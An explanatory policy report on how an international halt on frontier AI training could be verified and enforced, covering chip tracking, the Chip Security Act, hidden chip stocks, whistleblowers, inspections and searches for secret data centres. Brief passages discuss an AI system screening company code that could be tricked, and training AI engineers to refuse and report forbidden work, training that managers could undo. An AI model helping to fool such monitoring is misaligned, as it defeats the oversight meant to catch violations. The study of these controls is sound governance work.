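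The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chips can be tracked. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called mandatory tracking "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia's staff privately told Representative Bill Foster, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said the staff never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. It already sells a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres.

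Foster is a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way of showing whether they have been illegally diverted. The options in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) include ping-based checks, audits at the buyer's site and certificates from an American company that controls the chips.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, finds two weaknesses in the version a House committee passed in March 2026. First, the audits are optional and "periodic", so a smuggler might know when to move the chips back. Second, the deadline for the initial security measures had doubled from 180 days to one year, and stronger measures might not arrive until about four years after the law passed, because the Commerce Department would have two years to assess them and another two to require them.

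Congress may soon adopt some form of the act. In July, Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) reported that the Senate's annual defence bill would include it. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a group of chip bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Five days later, a senior House Republican published a defence bill that would require businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The House had not yet voted on it.

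Even a strict version would cover only part of what a halt needs, because the committee's text applies to exported chips and most AI computing power is in the United States. Knowing where a chip is also does not show how it is being used. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains that it is very difficult to check what a buyer in China intends to do with a chip, because the buyer can pass it on and shell companies can hide who benefits.

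### Foreign inspectors and domestic surveillance

Inspections could expose military and trade secrets, the problem Coe and Vaynman describe in arms control. American businesses accept permanent inspectors in some industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at every commercial nuclear power plant. But these inspectors work for the American government, and a Chinese official inspecting an American data centre would meet much more resistance.

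Scher and colleagues would let checks at sensitive sites rely more on automation and less on physical access. Armed forces might not accept an agreement without this concession, but a government that wanted to cheat would have good reason to do so at a military site.

Chinese officials also distrust American technology. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* links their recent questions about the security of Nvidia's chips to the proposed tracking law. Nvidia replied that its chips have no "kill switches" or secret backdoors. Ping-based tracking needs neither, but a chip that needed a regularly renewed licence to run would have something very like a kill switch.

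Governments could also misuse a register of chips and researchers against their own citizens. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but argue that the present race is more dangerous, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This argument will not persuade anyone who thinks superintelligence is far off. A system that covers only clusters of thousands of chips or more may be a better compromise for those people.

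### Training spread over many small sites

A government could avoid inspectors by dividing a training run among sites too small to require declaration. Five groups of 16 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in a year. The draft forbids linking them for this purpose, but finding them would be hard. Researchers keep developing training methods that need less communication, so slow connections between the groups may not prevent such a run.

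A frontier model is much harder to train this way. Repeating Grok 4's run in a year would take about 40,000 H100s, or 2,500 groups of 16. Somebody would have to buy, power and maintain all of them without attracting attention.

The number of groups needed would fall as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite research that found the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, about 90 groups could do what had required 2,500. This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips.

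Existing models could contribute to this research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the models of the time were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. OpenAI has since described how AI speeds up the company's work. If a halt let existing models run, inspectors might have to check what people asked the models to do, which would be much more intrusive than looking for training runs.

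### China's own chips

American location rules would not cover chips that Huawei makes for Chinese customers. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would monitor Chinese factories too if China joined, and any factory that refused monitoring would have to stop making AI chips. If China didn't join, the other countries could restrict its access to chips and chipmaking machines, but they would have no inspectors in its factories.

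China may also have chips that its own production figures don't include. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports allegations that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. Inspectors in Chinese factories would not find chips made in Taiwan, so they would need TSMC's old production records and Huawei's stock lists.

Shepardson and Freifeld report that the US House defence bill would press American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. This could keep China's chip output small and make it easier to monitor later. But it could also make China less willing to open its factories to inspectors, especially if China suspected that the United States would use their findings to choose its next restrictions.

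### Whether anyone would agree to it

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their proposed agreement does not exist. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years.

They propose starting by exchanging information and taking other small steps to build trust, then adding restrictions as support grows. Baker and colleagues think an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss could speed this up, as the Cuban missile crisis and the September 2001 attacks sped up cooperation on earlier dangers.

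Secure chips take years to develop, but political will can appear within weeks, so governments would have to fund much of the research before they wanted a halt. They would probably do so for other reasons, and export enforcement already gives them one. Rehman notes that the committee's version of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department record the location and user of every advanced chip that America exports. He wants Congress to require these records because treaty inspectors could use them later.

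## What a secret project could achieve and how it could be found

Even a careful count of the world's AI chips would miss some. A MIRI researcher's earlier guess was that it would miss 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents, though nobody knows the true number. Owners might hide chips before the count began. They might also buy up gaming chips and modify them, though the researcher thinks inspectors would probably notice that.

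### What the missing chips could train

One H100 running at the practical speed of 4 × 10^14 operations a second performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. The table applies this figure to both ends of the guess and to a point between them.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Operations in 100 days | Comparable training run | Time to repeat Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^25 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 years |
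| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Between Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 | 5 months |
| 500,000 | 1.7 × 10^27 | More than three times Grok 4 | 1 month |

The comparisons use estimates by Epoch AI, which puts the training compute of Claude Opus 4 at about 1.5 × 10^26 operations. A secret project with 10,000 chips could therefore train a model roughly on par with the leading ones of early 2025. With 500,000 chips, it could use more compute than any training run that has a public estimate, and probably match the largest models of early 2026, which informal estimates put at around 10^27 operations.

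Half a million chips is a lot for a project with no customers to serve. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 386,000 H100-equivalents for all its research and users at the end of 2024, and 1.7 million a year later. But the half-million figure is a guess at the number of hidden chips worldwide, and a single project could have that many only if one government had hidden nearly all of them. The project would also have to spread them out, because 500,000 H100-equivalents in one place would be among the largest data centres on Earth. The largest in May 2026, Meta's Prometheus site, had about 760,000, according to Epoch AI.

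Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, reach a higher figure by a different method in *How to Catch a GPU*. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's records, 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Most of those chips probably belong to unidentified ordinary businesses. However, knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and Epoch AI has matched only about 15% of the total to specific buildings.

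Both figures will also go out of date. If inspectors miss a fixed share of chips, the number they miss rises with the world's stock, which grew 2.6 times in the past year.

### Why the same model needs fewer chips each year

A project would need about 145,000 H100s to repeat Grok 4's training run in 100 days. If algorithms keep getting three times as efficient each year, the project could train an equally capable model with about 48,000 chips after one year, 16,000 after two and 5,400 after three.

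DeepSeek-V3 shows how large such savings can be. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), DeepSeek trained it in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million on better chips to train a version of Llama 3 that performed about as well or worse. A project with 10,000 chips could supply 2.8 million chip-hours in 12 days. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, which cover only the final training, not the research that made it so efficient.

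If everyone else stopped publishing such discoveries, a secret project would have to make them itself. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much computing that takes. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, then went back to the original papers and added up the computing each experiment used. About half of the innovations needed no more than eight H100 chips. A single H100 could repeat the experiments that produced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a little over a day. Nine of the 36 used almost no computing, usually because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of these still needed many chips for a brief test.

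On these numbers, a limit on chips would do little by itself to stop research. A server with eight H100s is far too small for inspectors to find reliably. But among innovations that used a significant amount of computing, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue to 2028, the typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 operations.

### Ideas that fail at scale

The study counts only what researchers reported in successful papers. It leaves out failed experiments, the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI, and much of the later work to check that an idea still helps in a large model. That checking matters because small tests can mislead. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites two senior Google researchers, Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, who report that many ideas work well in small experiments and poorly in large ones. It also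 cites research showing that some of the most important innovations have different benefits at different scales.

Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic says that a developer wants to have "algorithmically got the right thing" before committing to a long run. Grok 4 may show the risk of committing too early. xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it much better than smaller rivals, and some suspect that it lacked those rivals' improvements in method.

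If a secret project used two-thirds of its computing for experiments, its final training run could be only a third of the size in the table. It could reduce the computing needed for experiments by copying methods that others had already tested. Epoch AI looked for this effect at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that were catching up with the leaders. MiniMax did devote a larger share of its research computing to final training, but Z.ai did not. The chief executive of DeepSeek, the usual example of a company that does more with less computing, complained that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

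The law would slow research too. Scher informally estimates that criminal penalties and social stigma would cut the world's effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Hidden chips would also wear out, at perhaps 9% a year. If a tenth of the effort produced a tenth of the usual progress, better algorithms would add about 12% a year to what the chips could do (3^0.1 ≈ 1.12), just enough to offset the wear. With 1% of the effort, the hidden chips' effective capacity would fall by about 8% a year. But progress may not fall in proportion to effort, especially if the few remaining researchers were among the best.

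### When AI does the research

A secret project today needs both chips and experts. Scher points out that once AI systems can do most AI research, such a project will need only chips. By the earlier estimate, 10,000 H100s could run about 300 copies of a model with a trillion weights, each working on several tasks at once. For comparison, Meta lists 222 core contributors to Llama 3. The copies would not yet be as good as those people, but they could work around the clock and would not defect.

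Chips that are running AI models as researchers can't run experiments at the same time. If the project divided its 10,000 chips equally between the two, it could run 150 copies of the model and use the other 5,000 chips to test their ideas. Researchers disagree about how soon a shortage of computing power would slow such a project.

Scher suggests preventing the problem by keeping models bad at AI research, for example by limiting code to 5% of their training data. This would have been easier before coding agents became ordinary products. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI engineers to refuse forbidden work and report it. A secret project's managers could undo that training, but whoever did so would be one more person who knew about the project.

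### Three kinds of violator

Scher's June 2026 paper lists 28 ways to check that people are obeying a ban on AI research. Eight are for finding covert projects, twelve are for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, five concern known chips, and three would stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Many of the 28 work against only one or two of the violators Scher considers.

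One kind of secret project is a state programme with professional security and perhaps its own secret data centres. A second is an established company, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, that inspectors already know and that mostly obeys the law. A third is a small group with few resources, such as rogue academics who think the ban is wrong. Scher expects such a group to make slow progress unless it finds an entirely new approach to AI.

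### Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers

Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to find a covert project. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's reward scheme, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, could serve as a model. An AI scheme would need secure, anonymous channels and protection against retaliation. For people working on a state's secret programme, Scher adds guaranteed asylum for them and their families, since the government could otherwise punish relatives left behind.

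Employees also have to know that something is wrong. A technician may see chips running without knowing what the company told inspectors about them. Baker and colleagues propose letting staff read some of their employer's declarations in confidence. They also propose that inspectors meet staff regularly in person, so that managers could not easily keep inspectors and staff apart.

The chance of a leak depends strongly on how many people know. OpenAI lists 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google lists 1,254 to its Gemini models, not counting most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 300 people has a 0.5% chance of reporting a project in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.995^300, or about 78%. With 30 people, the chance falls to 14%. If a government chose 300 more loyal people,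 each with a 0.1% chance of reporting the project, the chance of at least one report would be 26%.

Whistleblowers are most likely to expose a secret project at a company, because companies have many staff who are free to leave. They might expose a state programme after some years, as a defector did with the Soviet biological weapons programme. A few friends who share a conviction are much less likely to report one another, although a large reward might tempt an acquaintance or their chip supplier to report them.

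### Spies, stings and interviews

Intelligence agencies can watch people and organisations already under suspicion. They can intercept messages, look for payments that suggest chip rentals or hiring, and talk to a researcher's friends. They would be most effective against a state programme that recruited well-known researchers, because they could notice that several had disappeared from public view.

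Finding a project that nobody suspects is harder. AI research has little physical presence beyond data centres and chips, and it can use few of them. Some violators may oppose a ban on principle and want to publish their results, which could expose them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already searches scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work. However, national agencies have often discovered nuclear violations, and Baker and colleagues would leave spying to them. Governments would be wary of giving an international body its own spies.

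An AI agreement could borrow from arms control treaties. From the first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms in 1972 to New START in 2010, these treaties allowed each side to monitor the other with its own satellites and sensors, and forbade interference with that monitoring.

Police could also run sting operations, in which an officer pretends to be recruiting staff or seeking chips for a secret laboratory. These work best against small groups, which have to find helpers and equipment among strangers. They would be less useful against a state, which can assign its own staff and take chips from its own stocks.

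Interviews depend on people giving something away by accident. Inspectors could ask researchers separately what they had worked on since the ban and compare the answers. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a site. Scher suggests that an official from the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That is a sensible protection at a company, but in a state programme the official might be there to make sure the researcher lied.

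Lie detectors would not solve this, because scientists have not established that polygraph tests are reliable for screening, even though the CIA and the National Security Agency require them of all their staff. Scher would fund research into better technology and use even weak signals as a reason to investigate further. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing such technology, because governments could abuse a lie detector that worked.

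### Short-notice inspections and resident auditors

Once inspectors know where a suspected site is, they need to get there before the evidence disappears. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory at short notice, and that member has no right to refuse. No country has used this power. For AI, Scher proposes search warrants from an international judge whom the host country has accepted, so that local officials could not block a search or warn the suspects.

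A large project would find it hard to move its hardware before inspectors arrived. Ten thousand H100s fill about 1,250 servers, weighing about 160 tonnes in total, while a small group's eight chips fit in one server that two people could load into a van. Files can be deleted quickly, but research tends to leave notes, messages and experiment logs in many places. Short-notice inspections would work best against a state or company that had put many chips in one building, if inspectors already knew where the building was. Police with an ordinary warrant could deal with most small groups.

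A known company can have inspectors on site all the time. MIRI imagines OpenAI staying in business but only building products from existing models, with a few American and Chinese auditors inside to confirm that it has stopped developing better ones. The auditors could not read everything, so Scher would have an AI system examine the company's code and report only possible violations. This would also keep trade secrets from the auditors. Someone would have to check that the company had submitted all its code and had not tricked the reviewing AI.

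Scher also suggests that companies register research plans in advance. A company that did forbidden research could then hardly call it an honest mistake, because it would have had to evade the register. Five or more employees from different departments could also sign regular statements that no such research was under way, and risk prosecution if they lied. These measures would probably keep a law-abiding company honest, but they would do nothing about a state laboratory or a group of academics that had never declared itself.

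### Searching for undeclared data centres

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. They could supply the chips both for running experiments and for AI systems that devise new experiments.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten say the building could be as small as 2,000 square metres but would need cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery. In the United States, 43% of very large commercial buildings have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of other commercial buildings, so a row of cooling towers beside a small building would look unusual in satellite images.

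Operators can cool a data centre of 1,000 H100-equivalents with air-cooled machines like those on the roofs of hospitals and supermarkets. A data centre of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. An image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample. It missed all four below that size, but four is too few to establish exactly how small a data centre must be to escape it. Intelligence agencies may well be able to find smaller data centres than the classifier can.

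Newer chips will make the search harder because they need less electricity for the same computing. Scher and Thiergart report that computing per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a site with chips three years newer could use roughly a quarter of the electricity, and 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 2.5 megawatts.

Electricity records could also reveal a secret data centre, because data centres draw nearly the same power day and night, while most businesses use less after closing. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and chip factories draw equally steady power. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which use as much as 500 megawatts. A government could hide its AI chips in a working cryptocurrency mine or smelter and attribute their electricity use to that business. It could also generate its own power instead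 of using the grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce enough electricity for 100,000 H100s.

All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. If an owner were, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think searchers could rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal. The owner might build underground or under water. As Baker and colleagues point out, only a few companies know how to build underwater data centres, so building one would create new potential whistleblowers.

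Satellites and power records could expose a large site run by a company or a careless state. A careful state might avoid detection, and a small group almost certainly would. Satellites can observe a country without its permission, but aircraft need access to its airspace, and power records come from its utilities, which the government could order to falsify them.

If inspectors can follow every new chip from the factory, they need to make this search only once, when the agreement begins. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search to fail before the other parts of an agreement, as better algorithms allow smaller sites to do dangerous training. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the number of chips needed to match Grok 4 in 100 days would fall below 10,000 in about two and a half years.

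### False alarms

A search of many sites will mostly flag ones that hide nothing forbidden. Suppose one of 1,000 candidate sites hides a forbidden project, and satellite analysis has a 90% chance of flagging it but also flags 5% of the others. The analysis would produce about 50 false alarms, and a flagged site would have less than a 2% chance of being the right one. If a separate source, such as payment records, had a 50% chance of flagging the right site and flagged 1% of the others, a site flagged by both would have about a 47% chance of hiding the project.

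Evidence of that quality is enough to justify an inspection but far too weak to justify an air strike. A government can refuse the inspection, and Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal as a violation, as nuclear inspectors in effect do. That rule would also punish honest governments that refused in order to protect military secrets.

### Sanctions, sabotage and force

What happens after a secret project is discovered depends mainly on who is responsible. A court can shut down a company and imprison its managers, and police can arrest a small group. A reader of the MIRI researcher's post suggested a harder case, a Latin American drug cartel. Cartels have money and weapons, might hire disaffected researchers, and have survived decades of police work. The researcher replied that existing chips would still have legal uses, so there would be no surplus for a cartel to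 buy, that governments would crack down on smuggling, and that few people know how to build a frontier model. This reply is fairly convincing for a project that needs 100,000 chips, but less so for one that needs 1,000.

If a state ran the project, MIRI would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, which take time. A project with 10,000 chips would need about four years to repeat Grok 4's training run, long enough for sanctions to hurt. With 500,000 chips, it would need a month and might finish before diplomats had agreed on a response.

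Faster measures are more dangerous. A cyberattack could corrupt the training run or damage the cooling system, and the attacker could deny responsibility. The victim might then move the project somewhere better hidden, as Iraq did after Israel bombed its reactor. A missile could destroy the data centre, but not a copy of the weights already moved elsewhere.

The MIRI researcher expects leaders who believe superintelligence would kill everyone to accept these dangers and tell other governments to prove they had stopped or lose their AI infrastructure. The researcher calls this "verification at gunpoint". The threat alone might deter cheating. But an accused government could not easily prove that it had no hidden data centre, just as Iraq could not prove in 2003 that it had no hidden weapons.

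The threat of attack is least believable against the United States and China, where it matters most because they have most of the world's AI industry. Both have nuclear weapons, so an attack by either on the other's data centres could start a war that killed more people than the disaster behind the halt. A war would also make both sides want better AI. In practice, if one great power cheated, its rival would probably punish it only by leaving the agreement and resuming development too.

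### Why a halt becomes harder to enforce with time

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they decide to later. The paper describes 15 developments that would make this harder and rates how easily governments could undo each one. It rates four as reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and states' refusal to admit inspectors. It rates six as difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to places where nobody can track them. Barnett considers the other five almost impossible to undo, including progress in algorithms, because nobody can erase knowledge of a better training method.

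Creating a dangerous model is also on that list, even if its developer never releases it, because the developer could not prove to a rival country that it had deleted every copy. Inspectors would then have to watch for anyone running the model, which could mean monitoring very small groups of chips. If a halt came before such a model existed, inspectors might not need to monitor those small groups.

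Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The number of chips needed to train a model matching Grok 4 in 100 days would fall below 10,000 in two and a half years at the lowest rate and in about eight months at the highest. Political obstacles to a halt could also grow, because businesses and armies will depend more on AI and investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving.

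Governments will not be able to tell from any single event that they have waited too long. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Barnett concludes that governments should prepare early. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away could object that this argument applied equally well ten years ago and will still apply in ten years. Barnett answers that the preparations cost relatively little and do not commit anyone to a halt.

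Governments could make secret projects easier to find by requiring companies to report dangerous capabilities and large stocks of chips. The United States and China could also begin exchanging the locations of their major data centres. Other proposals would have greater drawbacks. Barnett wants governments to discourage sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would rent computing from large cloud companies instead. This would keep chips where inspectors could find them, but it would also give a few companies even more control over who can use AI. Export controls that kept chipmaking in a few countries would protect the existing manufacturers from competition.

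Governments could begin some measures after a disaster, such as interviews and rewards for whistleblowers. A register of chips would be less effective if it began then, because investigators may never trace chips that smugglers moved years earlier. Secure chips would also need an earlier start, because they would take years to develop and install. Inspectors who arrived after a catastrophe would have to work with whatever chips and records already existed.
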